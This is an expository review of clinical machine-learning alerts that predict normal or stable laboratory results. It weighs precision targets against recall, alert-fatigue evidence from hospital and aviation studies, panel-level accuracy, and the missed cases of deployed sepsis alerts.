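Relaxing the target can raise recall considerably in the middle of the range. *Has the Flood Entered the Basement?*, a review of machine learning in laboratory medicine, describes a neural network by Yu and colleagues that predicts 12 intensive-care tests and chooses which to skip. Skipping 15 percent of tests kept accuracy in classifying results as normal or abnormal above 95 percent, and skipping 33 percent kept it above 90 percent. Those figures pool all 12 tests, so a hospital can't use them to compare tests when choosing which to start with.

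### Albumin at two hospitals

Albumin, a protein made by the liver, is low in the blood of many sick patients, and only 16 percent of albumin results at Stanford were normal. The Stanford albumin model had an AUROC of 0.92, the same as the troponin and sodium models, but albumin was one of the tests for which no usable threshold met the target. The procedure then fell back on a threshold at which the model always favored doing the test. Recall was therefore roughly zero for albumin, compared with 79 percent for troponin and 35 percent for sodium.

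When Xu and colleagues ran the Stanford albumin model on University of Michigan patients, its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.73. They attribute the drop to differences between the two patient populations. At Michigan, 57 percent of albumin results were normal. Abnormal results in a healthier population may lie closer to the cutoff for normal, which would make them harder to tell apart from normal ones.

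The PPV of an alert threshold depends on the base rate at the hospital that uses it. Suppose a Michigan team sets an albumin threshold that gives a PPV of 90 percent with 57 percent of results normal. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same at Stanford, where 16 percent are normal, PPV would drop to 56 percent, and nearly half of the alerts would be wrong. In the other direction, a threshold that gave 90 percent at Stanford would give about 98 percent in Michigan. That alert would be safe, but it would miss normal results that a local threshold could catch. Even these estimates are optimistic, because AUROC actually fell.

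A model does not always perform worse when it is transferred to another hospital. The Stanford sodium model did better in Michigan (AUROC 0.91) than at Stanford (0.87). The simple baseline also did better in Michigan, 0.87 against 0.79, so sodium results there were easier to predict with either method. The researchers suspect that Michigan doctors were repeating sodium tests more often than they needed to. If so, predictive alerts work best where unnecessary testing is most common, and would work less well at a hospital that has already tried to reduce it.

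### Normal results and stable results

The albumin result looks odd in practical terms, because albumin changes slowly and Xu and colleagues list it among the tests that rarely have a medical reason to be repeated daily. Still, Stanford doctors repeated 18 percent of albumin tests within 24 hours. A model that predicts normal results cannot flag most of these repeats, because they come back abnormal, as the previous result did.

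Predicting stability changes the picture. *Probabilistic Prediction of Laboratory Test Information Yield* (2024) reports recall for six repeat tests at a precision of 90 percent, with a stable result as the positive outcome: 100 percent for platelets, 99 for albumin, 60 for hemoglobin, 54 for potassium, 35 for creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and 29 for white blood cells. Four of these tests also have published figures for predicting a normal result:

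| Test | Recall for normal results (95% target) | Recall for stable results (90% precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin | about 0% | 99% |
| Hemoglobin | 17% | 60% |
| Potassium | 91% | 54% |
| Creatinine | 83% | 35% |

The two columns come from different models and different targets, so the exact gaps between them are not very informative. However, the reversal is too large for those differences alone to explain. Albumin and hemoglobin are poor candidates for an alert about normal results but good candidates for one about stable results, and the opposite is true for potassium and creatinine.

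Part of the reason is biological. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly 2 billion laboratory measurements from more than 1.6 million people and reported, for each test, the ratio of variation within one person to variation between people. The ratios were about 0.2 to 0.6 for red blood cell count, which tracks hemoglobin, and for two other red-cell measures. Each person's values on these tests stay within a narrow range, and for a patient with long-standing anemia that whole range is abnormal. The ratios for potassium, sodium, glucose and calcium were about 0.7 to 1.2, so one person's values vary over much of the population's range. A patient's potassium can therefore stay normal for a week and still move enough from day to day to count as changed.

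*Confidence-based laboratory test reduction recommendation algorithm* shows the same contrast for a single test in a single group of patients. It presents a deep-learning model that predicts whether the next hemoglobin result will be normal and whether it will be stable, with an AUROC of 0.96 for both. Only 15 percent of the results were normal, and the model's "normal" predictions were right 74 percent of the time, 59 points above the base rate. About 97.4 percent were stable, and its "stable" predictions were right 97.5 percent of the time, about 0.1 points above the base rate.

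The stability model is still useful because it could decline to predict a result when it was unsure. It made predictions for 84 percent of orders, and 97 percent of those results were stable. Without this option, the model predicted every order and the base rate of stable results was 91 percent, which implies that roughly four in ten of the results it had declined to predict had changed. It called nearly all the others stable, so almost all of its usefulness came from declining to predict the uncertain ones. Comparing PPV with the base rate among the answered orders alone would miss this benefit.

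Similarly, the most likely reason for the perfect recall for platelets at 90 percent precision is that about nine in ten repeat results, or more, were stable to begin with. For tests like platelet counts and albumin, a hospital may do as well with a fixed rule against repeating the test within a day or two. The case for a model is stronger for hemoglobin, where only some results are predictable and the doctor needs help telling which.

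### Deciding what counts as stable

The laboratory's reference range defines "normal", but "stable" has no standard definition, and the one chosen largely determines the base rate. The stability models behind the six recall figures leave the definition open until the alert is in use. They predict a range of plausible values with a probability for each, and a designer then adds up the probability that falls within the limits chosen for "stable".

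Suppose a patient's last hemoglobin was 9.2 g/dL, and the model predicts a normal distribution for the next one, with a mean of 9.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If stable means within 1 g/dL of the last value, the limits are 8.2 and 10.2, and the probability of a stable result is 94 percent. If stable means within 0.5 g/dL, the limits are 8.7 and 9.7, and the probability is 64 percent. An alert that requires a probability of at least 90 percent would fire under the wider definition but not the narrower one.

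When the "stable" band is very narrow, measurement error limits how well a model can predict whether a result will stay within it. *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (Manathunga, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) studies the fingerstick hemoglobin readings that blood banks take from donors. In its simulations, the error of one reading has a standard deviation of 0.6 g/dL. Each reading has its own error, so the difference between two readings has twice the error variance of one, and a standard deviation of 0.85 g/dL. If those errors follow a bell curve, two readings from a person whose hemoglobin has not changed will differ by more than 1 g/dL about a quarter of the time. No model can reliably predict such differences. Hospital laboratories use blood from a vein, which varies less, so the limit is milder on a ward, but the same problem affects any test whose normal day-to-day noise is close to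 the width of the "stable" band.

A narrow definition of normal, which treats small changes as important, may lower recall without making patients much safer. Shah and colleagues compared the standard reference range, which is the same for everyone, with personal ranges calculated only from each patient's own earlier results. In intensive-care patients, the standard range labeled 50 percent of results abnormal and the personal ranges labeled 68 percent. For an alert with a 90 percent target, that change alone would raise the required likelihood ratio from about 9 to about 19, which would greatly lower recall. Yet results outside the personal ranges had almost no association with death or other bad outcomes, so the stricter definition would protect few patients.

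Their own method combines the two approaches by estimating a range from the patient's history and constraining it to what is usual in healthy people. It labeled 56 percent of the intensive-care results abnormal. Among patients whose results were normal by the standard range, 13 percent of those flagged by this method died in the hospital, compared with 10 percent of those flagged by the purely personal ranges. That difference is modest, and it concerns prognosis rather than whether a doctor would have acted on the result.

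### Newer models of laboratory results

Most work since 2019 has tried to predict more tests, or to predict them in finer detail. Valderrama, Niven and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Abnormal Laboratory Blood Test Results in the Intensive Care Unit*, predicted normal and abnormal results for 18 tests, adding features that measure how strongly a patient's past results constrain the next one.

In *LabTOP*, Im, Oh and Choi (2025) used one model for all laboratory tests instead of a separate model for each. They write out each patient's stay as text, listing every drug, procedure and test result in chronological order, and train a small language model on it. To predict a result, the model receives everything recorded up to that moment and the name of the test, and generates the value digit by digit. The training data come from three public collections of intensive-care records, two American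 and one Swiss.

This approach can cover tests too rare to justify their own model, but it doesn't give an alert designer a PPV. At each step the model outputs only the most probable digit, so the prediction is a single number. To find the PPV of a predicted creatinine of 1.2, a designer has to work out how often the true value is close enough to 1.2 to count as stable. The designer could estimate this from the probabilities the model assigns to other digits or by comparing past predictions with results, but either method adds a second step that needs its own held-out data.

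The model that Shah and colleagues built gives a range for the next value. Its typical error in predicting that value was about a fifth lower than the error from repeating the last one. The range narrowed as a patient accumulated results, up to about 30 of them, and widened as the time to the next test grew. An alert that used the range would therefore fire most often for patients with many recent results, such as those who have had blood drawn every morning for a week, and these are the patients a stability alert is meant for.

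Recall at a fixed PPV depends on the cases where the model is most confident, so lower average error doesn't necessarily mean higher recall. The older figures for each test are still more useful than a newer model's average error for choosing which test to put an alert on.

### Panels

Doctors usually order blood tests in panels, and an alert about a panel has to be right about every component. A blood-count alert might fire only when separate models for hemoglobin, white cells and platelets each predict a stable result. If each prediction is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right together only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

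| Components in the panel | All right if each is right 90% of the time | All right if each is right 95% of the time | PPV each needs for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (blood count) | 73% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 8 (basic metabolic panel) | 43% | 66% | 98.7% |
| 14 (comprehensive metabolic panel) | 23% | 49% | 99.2% |

Raising the target positive predictive value from 90 to 96.5 percent roughly triples the likelihood ratio that each component's model has to reach, and raising it from 90 to 98.7 percent multiplies that ratio by more than eight.

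Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic for a blood count. A patient who receives a lot of intravenous fluid has diluted blood, so hemoglobin, white cells and platelets can all drop at once, and the models would tend to be wrong on the same orders. The combined PPV would be 90 percent if all the errors occurred on the same panels and 70 percent if no two occurred on the same panel. The true figure must lie between these limits, and a hospital can find it only by checking whole panels in its own data.

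Recall for the whole panel also falls, because the least predictable component limits it. At 90 percent precision, the stability models identified 29 percent of stable white-cell results, 60 percent of stable hemoglobin results and every stable platelet result. If the three alerts fired independently, they would all fire on about 17 percent of fully stable panels. Even with complete overlap, they could hardly exceed 29 percent. Raising each component's threshold to bring the whole panel up to 90 percent precision would lower these figures further.

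A designer can avoid multiplying the errors by using one model to predict whether every component of the panel will be stable, with one threshold on that prediction. The model can then learn that the components tend to change together, and the PPV describes the alert that the doctor sees. However, the base rate is lower. If hemoglobin, white cells and platelets were stable in 90, 80 and 95 percent of repeats, and changed independently, all three would be stable in 68 percent of panels. An alert for hemoglobin alone would meet a 90 percent target without any model, while the panel alert would need a likelihood ratio of about 4.

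Xu and colleagues instead predicted each component of a panel separately. They point out that a doctor often cares about only one or two components, such as the sodium in a metabolic panel, and separate predictions let the doctor decide which ones matter. A doctor watching for bleeding needs a high PPV for hemoglobin, while a wrong prediction about platelets matters little. This approach works for a display that lists a probability beside each component. It works less well for a pop-up that proposes cancelling the order, because cancelling removes every component, including those the doctor had not been thinking about. For that kind of alert, the PPV target should apply to the whole panel.

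The blood-count alert that Liang and colleagues tested at Stanford covers three main components. In *Impact of a Machine Learning Driven Smartalert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering*, Acharya, Liang and colleagues plan to extend it to the basic metabolic panel, which has eight. For two of those eight, potassium and creatinine, the stability models identified 54 and 35 percent of stable results. If those two alerts fired independently, they would both fire on about 19 percent of fully stable panels, and the other six components would reduce that share further.

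## The alert fatigue argument for fixing precision first

A blood-count alert held to a PPV of 90 percent may catch fewer than one in five fully stable panels. Designers usually justify that loss by pointing to alert fatigue. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each interruption costs a clinician some attention.
2. Clinicians respond less to alerts that are often wrong.
3. The lost response spreads to alerts that are right.
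4. A team should therefore fix precision first and accept whatever recall is left.

Some of the evidence comes from hospital records, and much of the rest from aviation psychology, where researchers have long studied how people work with imperfect alarms.

### The cost of an interruption

Khan and Schnipper cite a large academic health system where interruptive alerts for inpatients fired 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds per alert. Across a whole health system, 71 hours a month is little time, and such short interactions suggest that clinicians dismissed most of the alerts after a glance.

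The count does not include an alert's effect on the task it interrupts. Clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital told Khan and Schnipper that they are more likely to click through an alert when they are busy with something important, such as writing admission orders. A stability alert has to open at such a moment, so the timing that justifies the interruption also makes clinicians more likely to dismiss the alert reflexively.

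Correct alerts interrupt clinicians as much as false ones, so alert fatigue is a reason to limit the total number of alerts, which a PPV target does only indirectly. The number of alerts equals the number of positive cases times recall, divided by PPV. When positive cases are rare, most alerts are false, and raising PPV removes many of them. Clinicians can still be interrupted constantly at a high PPV if positive cases are common. The Stanford potassium alert, for example, would have fired on 87 percent of orders at a PPV of 92 percent. A team worried mainly about clinicians' attention would do better to agree on a limit for the number of alerts.

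### Responses to warnings that are often wrong

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the PPV of a warning and measured how quickly people reacted to it. Participants also did a background tracking task, and they received bonuses and penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to warnings. Responses were fast when PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. At middle-to-low values, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow.

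The participants' strategies were close to optimal for the payoffs, so their slow reactions to unreliable warnings were sensible. Different bonuses would have produced different reactions at the same PPV. The experiment is evidence that PPV affects response, but not that there is a fixed PPV below which people stop responding.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Each student did 80 half-minute trials, half of which included a failure. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 48 of the 80 trials. One of these gave 32 false alarms, and the other missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance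 which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Recall | – | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| True alarms that students acted on | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Seconds to respond to any failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy in telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

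Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. The miss-prone alarm resembled a precision-first alert, with perfect PPV and low recall. Students who had it did about as well as those with no alarm, because they kept watching the gauge and caught 95 percent of the failures that the alarm missed. Watching the gauge hurt their tracking, though, and students with either imperfect alarm tracked the marker less accurately, on average, than students with none. The groups were small (seven or eight students each), and the results don't cover PPVs between 56 and 100 percent.

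A smaller reduction in PPV had a different effect in Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots did a similar tracking task while monitoring a cockpit display for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses over 80 aircraft, so its PPV and recall were both 78 percent. In the second, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses, so PPV fell to 72 percent and recall rose to 91 percent. The pilots complied less with the second alert but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a designer can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. The comparison is somewhat weakened by running across two experiments, but it is direct evidence that a loss of precision is not always harmful.

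People can also trust a poor warning too much. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), participants partly adjusted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to uninformative warnings until the experiment ended.

### What override rates can show

The usual evidence for alert fatigue in hospitals is the override rate, which reviews put between 49 and 96 percent for drug alerts. In *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 studies and found that the PPV of such alerts was mostly between 20 and 40 percent. They assumed that clinicians override alerts because the alerts are so often wrong, but did not test this, since they excluded studies of whether physicians follow alerts.

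Override rates are a poor measure of alert fatigue. If 30 percent of alerts are correct, a clinician who judged every alert perfectly would override 70 percent, which is near the middle of the reported range. An exhausted clinician could have the same override rate, so to tell the two apart, researchers have to know how often clinicians override correct alerts.

Alerts about repeated laboratory tests come closer to showing this. *Once-per-visit alerts* (2019) describes alerts at a 1,200-bed academic hospital that fired when a doctor reordered one of 18 tests during the same admission. Nearly all such repeats are unnecessary, so the alerts were rarely wrong, and doctors complied with 54.5 percent of them. In the review *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals*, compliance with laboratory alerts ranges from 24 to 69 percent. At the low end, *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily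 repeated serology tests* describes a heart surgery department where doctors still ordered 380 of the 500 hepatitis B tests that alerts had flagged as possibly redundant.

Doctors ignore a large share of correct alerts, even when false alerts are rare. They also sometimes act on alerts that are unlikely to be right. In the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial, clinicians chose to assess the patient at 42 percent of the pop-up visits, although the estimated risk could be as low as 2 percent. A suicide attempt is so serious that a small chance of one justifies a conversation. Repeating a hepatitis test unnecessarily costs little, so doctors give less attention to an alert about it, even a correct one.

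### Whether the damage spreads to correct alerts

The argument for high precision depends heavily on the claim that false alerts weaken clinicians' response to true ones. Without that effect, each false alert would waste only a few seconds of a clinician's time.

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms weakened students' response to true ones, mainly by slowing it. Students who had heard many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true one as students with a perfect alarm, and probably spent the extra second checking the gauge. They still acted on 93 percent of true alarms, against 96 percent in the perfect-alarm group, and went along with only 35 percent of false ones. They also tracked the marker worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until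 it sounded. They seem to have distrusted the alarm as a whole.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analyzed radar data around 495 real alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Forty-five percent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change.

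The two settings differ in how easily people could check the alarm. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and can often see a conflict forming, while the students had to work out from an awkward dial whether the reading lay outside a range that changed on every trial. If that explains the difference, false alerts should do more damage where the clinician has little independent information. This may be true of sepsis alerts, since the early signs are ambiguous. Stability alerts fall somewhere in between, because a doctor can check the last five results in seconds but can't see the next one.

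Doctors also get lopsided feedback on a stability alert, because they see the next morning's result only if they override it. If they accept the alert, they cancel the test and never learn whether the result would have changed. They will therefore judge the alert mostly by the cases in which they overrode it. If they override mainly when a patient seems unsettled, the alert will be wrong more often in those cases than overall, and it will look less accurate than it is.

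The interviews by Khan and Schnipper are the most direct hospital evidence that distrust spreads from false alerts to correct ones. Clinicians said that too many false positives had made them lose trust in alerts, and that they ended up overriding most of them, appropriate or not. The interviews record what 15 people said about their own behavior, so they cannot establish how many correct alerts they missed, or how much of the loss of trust came from false positives rather than the number of alerts. The same clinicians accepted false positives when the condition was serious, and one described them as "tolerable" in such cases.

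### Volume and repetition

Lowering an alert threshold usually increases both the total number of alerts and the number of false ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some possible causes of alert fatigue. They analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted about 19 percent of the reminders but less than 1 percent of the drug alerts, a rate too low for the researchers to detect much.

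Clinicians' acceptance rates were 30 percent lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled was not associated with acceptance. These associations come from comparing clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may also have more complicated patients, though the researchers adjusted for the number of other illnesses. Oddly, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders.

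If the 30 percent drop were causal, adding a reminder could reduce the total number accepted, even if the new reminder was always right. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14 percent, or 0.56 per visit. This is a strong argument for limiting the number of alerts clinicians see, but it doesn't depend on the alerts' PPV.

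Ancker and colleagues wanted to measure uninformative alerts but could not review more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in, reasoning that a repeated alert is often equivalent to a false alarm. The two differ in PPV terms, because a reminder that a patient still needs a flu vaccine is just as correct the fourth time as the first. Their finding about repeats may therefore show that clinicians tire of correct alerts that contain no new information, a problem that no PPV target would catch. A stability alert is at risk of this problem because doctors reorder the same test each morning and the same patients remain stable for days.

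The evidence on fatigue over time is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no decline in acceptance for six newly launched reminders, though they cite another study in which response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent in 36 weeks. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors for 18 months at a Seoul hospital whose record system showed drug alerts as text beneath the order line instead of as pop-ups. Doctors overrode 61.9 percent of 2.7 million alerts, and the rate began to climb after about a year. It averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, with larger increases among doctors who received more alerts. Moving alerts out of pop-ups may therefore not prevent a decline in acceptance.

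### Correct alerts that tell clinicians nothing new

*For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?* reports that Dutch general practitioners did not want software to support rules they thought doctors already followed for nearly every patient. Nor did they want it for rules that few doctors followed, possibly because they disagreed with them. Khan and Schnipper heard something similar from clinicians in Boston, who called some drug alerts "good to know" but said the alerts often did not change what they did.

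Acute kidney injury is a harder test of the argument for fixing precision first. Its definition rests largely on a rise in creatinine, which software can check in the laboratory results, so an alert for it is accurate by construction. Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested such alerts in a randomized trial and found no overall benefit for patients. False alerts were not the reason. The creatinine results were already in the chart, where an attentive doctor would have seen them, and the diagnosis does not point to a single treatment.

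Supporters of precision can fairly reply that accuracy is necessary even if it is not sufficient. A stability alert also has two advantages over a kidney alert, because it predicts something that is not yet in the chart and proposes one simple action. But it faces a similar difficulty, since a doctor who orders a daily blood count out of habit, or because the team expects it, may already believe that the result will be unchanged.

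### Effective recall

A simple calculation illustrates how the argument moves from alert fatigue to a precision-first design. A case benefits only if the alert fires and the clinician acts on it, so effective recall is recall multiplied by the share of correct alerts that clinicians heed. The example below compares two thresholds for one model in a population with 1,000 positive cases. The response rates and PPVs are assumed for illustration and do not come from any study.

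| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| PPV (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Correct alerts | 800 | 400 |
| All alerts | 1,600 | 444 |
| Correct alerts heeded (assumed) | 20% | 60% |
| Cases caught | 160 | 240 |
| Effective recall | 16% | 24% |
| Alerts per case caught | 10 | 1.9 |

The argument for fixing precision first is most persuasive under these assumptions, because the stricter alert catches 50% more cases with fewer than a third of the interruptions.

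The result depends entirely on the tripling of the response rate. When recall halves, the response rate has to more than double for the stricter alert to catch more cases:

| Correct alerts heeded at 80% recall | Effective recall | Share that must be heeded at 40% recall to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 40% |
| 30% | 24% | 60% |
| 45% | 36% | 90% |
| 55% | 44% | 110% (impossible) |

If clinicians already heed more than half of an alert's correct firings, even perfect compliance cannot make up for halving its recall. Doctors complied with 54.5 percent of the once-per-visit laboratory alerts, so halving the recall of an alert like that would reduce the number of correct alerts they act on. A drug alert that clinicians almost always dismiss could benefit from the same trade, because compliance has room to more than double.

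Differences in response as large as the one in the example are hard to find. In the New York data, clinicians who received fewer reminders per visit than the median accepted 26.7 percent of them, against 15.8 percent for the rest, a ratio of 1.7. Sorting clinicians by their share of repeated reminders gives a ratio of 1.5. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the miss-prone alarm acted on all of its true alarms, and students with the false-alarm-prone one acted on 93 percent. The first group caught 8 of 40 failures by responding to the alarm, and the second caught about 37. The first group did better overall only because they found most of the remaining failures themselves.

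A more modest tightening is more likely to help. In the earlier example with three groups of repeat orders, requiring a probability of at least 0.90 for each alert raised PPV from 90 to 97 percent and cut recall from 84 to 58 percent. For doctors to heed as many correct alerts as they did under the looser rule, the share of correct alerts they heed would have to rise by about 45 percent, for example from 50 to 73 percent. Nothing in the evidence suggests that doctors would respond that strongly to a drop from one false alert in ten to one in thirty.

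Effective recall for a single alert leaves out how that alert changes clinicians' responses to other alerts. If false alerts from one model make clinicians dismiss pharmacy warnings more readily, the harm will show up in figures that the model's designers never look at. This favors precision, because the team that sets a loose threshold does not bear all the harm it causes.

A high standard before launch also matters because alerts can be easy to add and hard to remove. At Brigham and Women's, the information systems team reviews alerts that clinicians accept 1 percent of the time or less, and it retires zero to two a month from a pool of thousands. Staff involved in approving alerts told Khan and Schnipper that safety leaders fear a missed alert more than a false one. An information systems employee considered 20 percent acceptance really good. Under these conditions, a PPV requirement before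 launch may be the only thing that obliges anyone to think about false alerts.

### Why 90 percent

No study appears to have shown clinicians the same alert at PPVs of 70, 80 and 90 percent and compared their responses. Getty and colleagues found that people responded faster as PPV rose, which supports a higher PPV but does not identify a specific target. Dixon and colleagues tested PPVs of 56 and 100 percent. Wickens and Colcombe tested 72 and 78 percent and found better overall performance at 72 percent, where recall was higher.

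The closest thing to a published cutoff is a reliability of about 75 percent. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work indicating that when an automated aid's reliability is below roughly that level, people may keep depending on it even though they would do better without it. Reliability here is the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to alert, so it does not determine PPV. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both imperfect alarms had a reliability of 60 percent, but one had a PPV of 56 percent and the other 100 percent.

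Clinicians also probably could not tell a PPV of 90 percent from one of 80 percent, even after seeing 20 alerts and learning whether each was right. About a third of clinicians would see three or more errors at 90 percent, and about a fifth would see two or fewer at 80 percent. Many clinicians using the less precise alert would therefore see fewer errors than many using the more precise one. Displaying the PPV in the alert might help, if clinicians believed it.

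A 90 percent target is therefore a convention. It may still be reasonable for a particular test, but the justification would have to come from the consequences of a wrong alert, because the research on fatigue does not provide one.

### Predicting whether the clinician will accept

Some teams have instead tried to reduce fatigue by training a model to predict whether a clinician will follow an alert, then suppressing the alerts that clinicians would probably ignore. Researchers did this at eight hospitals in the Partners HealthCare system for alerts about duplicate laboratory test orders. They trained logistic regression models on 60,399 alerts, using clinician and patient characteristics, and the best model reached an AUROC of 0.82. They estimated that it could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests, which means clinicians would have acted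 on only about one in ten of the alerts it removed.

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, deployed a machine learning filter for interruptive alerts at a New York hospital system, where the number of these alerts had grown from 13 to 107 in six years. They applied it to a shingles vaccination reminder that clinicians responded to in any way only 16 percent of the time. The model relied heavily on each clinician's past responses to the reminder, because some clinicians never responded and others did so 92 percent of the time. In past data, clinicians had ignored 99.8 percent of the reminders that the model ranked in the bottom half for likelihood of a response.

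The researchers switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It suppressed 44 percent of the reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccinations a week with the filter on and 331 with it off. That difference is well within chance, although three weeks of each is too short to rule out a small drop in orders.

If fewer useless alerts made clinicians more attentive to the remaining ones, responses in the trial should have risen in the weeks with the filter on. Clinicians responded to 1,118 reminders a week with the filter and 1,166 without it. This is weak evidence against a quick recovery of attention, because the reminder appeared in a side tab instead of a pop-up, and a week may be too short for habits to change. A higher acceptance rate would not prove that clinicians are paying more attention, because the share of displayed reminders they act on rises whenever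 a filter removes the ones they ignore.

Acceptance and correctness are different properties of an alert. For a stability alert, the combinations are:

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Result would have been stable | A needless test is cancelled | A needless test runs |
| Result would have changed | A useful test is cancelled | A useful test runs, after a pointless interruption |

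A higher PPV threshold reduces the share of incorrect alerts (the bottom row). An acceptance filter removes alerts that doctors would reject (the right-hand column), whether or not they are correct, and does little to prevent the worst outcome, in which a doctor accepts an incorrect alert and cancels a useful test. Using only the filter could leave a hospital with alerts that doctors readily accept but that are often wrong. It would be safer to set the threshold for correctness first and then apply the filter to the remaining alerts.

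Acceptance carries some clinical information. At the Partners hospitals, clinicians were less likely to cancel a duplicate test when the patient's previous result had been abnormal, which is often a good reason to repeat it. But a filter also learns clinicians' habits, so a doctor who dismisses every alert will stop seeing them, and that doctor may be the one who orders the most needless tests. Nobody can observe how the doctor would have responded to a suppressed alert, so the model gets no evidence that a habit has changed. A hospital could avoid this by still showing a small random share of the alerts that the filter would have suppressed.

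## Missed cases: which errors a high PPV prevents and which it allows

A false stability alert can lead a doctor to cancel a useful test. The worst outcome with a deterioration alert is that a patient becomes seriously ill and the alert never fires. Raising the PPV target makes false alerts rarer and missed cases more common, so a 90 percent target is cautious for stability alerts but risky for deterioration alerts.

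### The same target on 1,000 patients

Suppose one model covers 1,000 patients due for a repeat blood test, 800 of whom will have stable results, and a second model covers another 1,000 patients, 40 of whom will deteriorate. The table shows each alert at a strict threshold, with a PPV of 90 percent, and at a more lenient one. The numbers are invented, and the strict deterioration alert performs better than any of the real systems described below.

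| | Stability, strict | Stability, lenient | Deterioration, strict | Deterioration, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 800 | 10 | 150 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 680 | 9 | 30 |
| PPV | 90% | 85% | 90% | 20% |
| Recall | 56% | 85% | 23% | 75% |
| Wrong alerts | 50 changed results called stable | 120 changed results called stable | 1 unneeded check | 120 unneeded checks |
| Cases with no alert | 350 needless draws | 120 needless draws | 31 patients deteriorate without warning | 10 patients deteriorate without warning |

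Both lenient alerts are wrong 120 times. When the stability alert is wrong, a patient's changed results may go unseen, whereas a wrong deterioration alert leads a nurse or doctor to check on someone who is all right.

The strict threshold is the more cautious choice for the stability alert, because each stable result it misses leads to only one needless draw. Loosening it saves 230 more draws but hides up to 70 more changes. PPV falls by only 5 points, although the number of wrong alerts more than doubles. Even the strict alert fires on 50 of the 200 changed results, or a quarter. PPV does not measure this share, so a hospital worried about missed changes should also ask for the false-positive rate.

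Some of those changes would not have mattered, because a wrong stability alert does harm only if the doctor accepts it, the change calls for treatment, and nobody notices the problem in another way before the next test.

With the strict threshold for the deterioration alert, staff make 119 fewer unneeded checks but receive 21 fewer warnings. If a check takes five minutes, the hospital saves about ten hours of staff time and loses the chance to treat 21 patients earlier. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the harms of the two errors compare, but few clinicians would accept it without knowing who else was watching those patients.

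### Sepsis and deterioration alerts in use

Most deterioration alerts in use have a PPV far below 90 percent, and many still miss a large share of cases. The best-studied example is a model that predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

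Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, in a 2021 study summarized in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The alert fired in 18 percent of hospitalizations. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the alert missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who did (67 percent). Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Singh attributed the gap to the definition of sepsis Epic used to build the model, which relied on billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. As a result, the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized.

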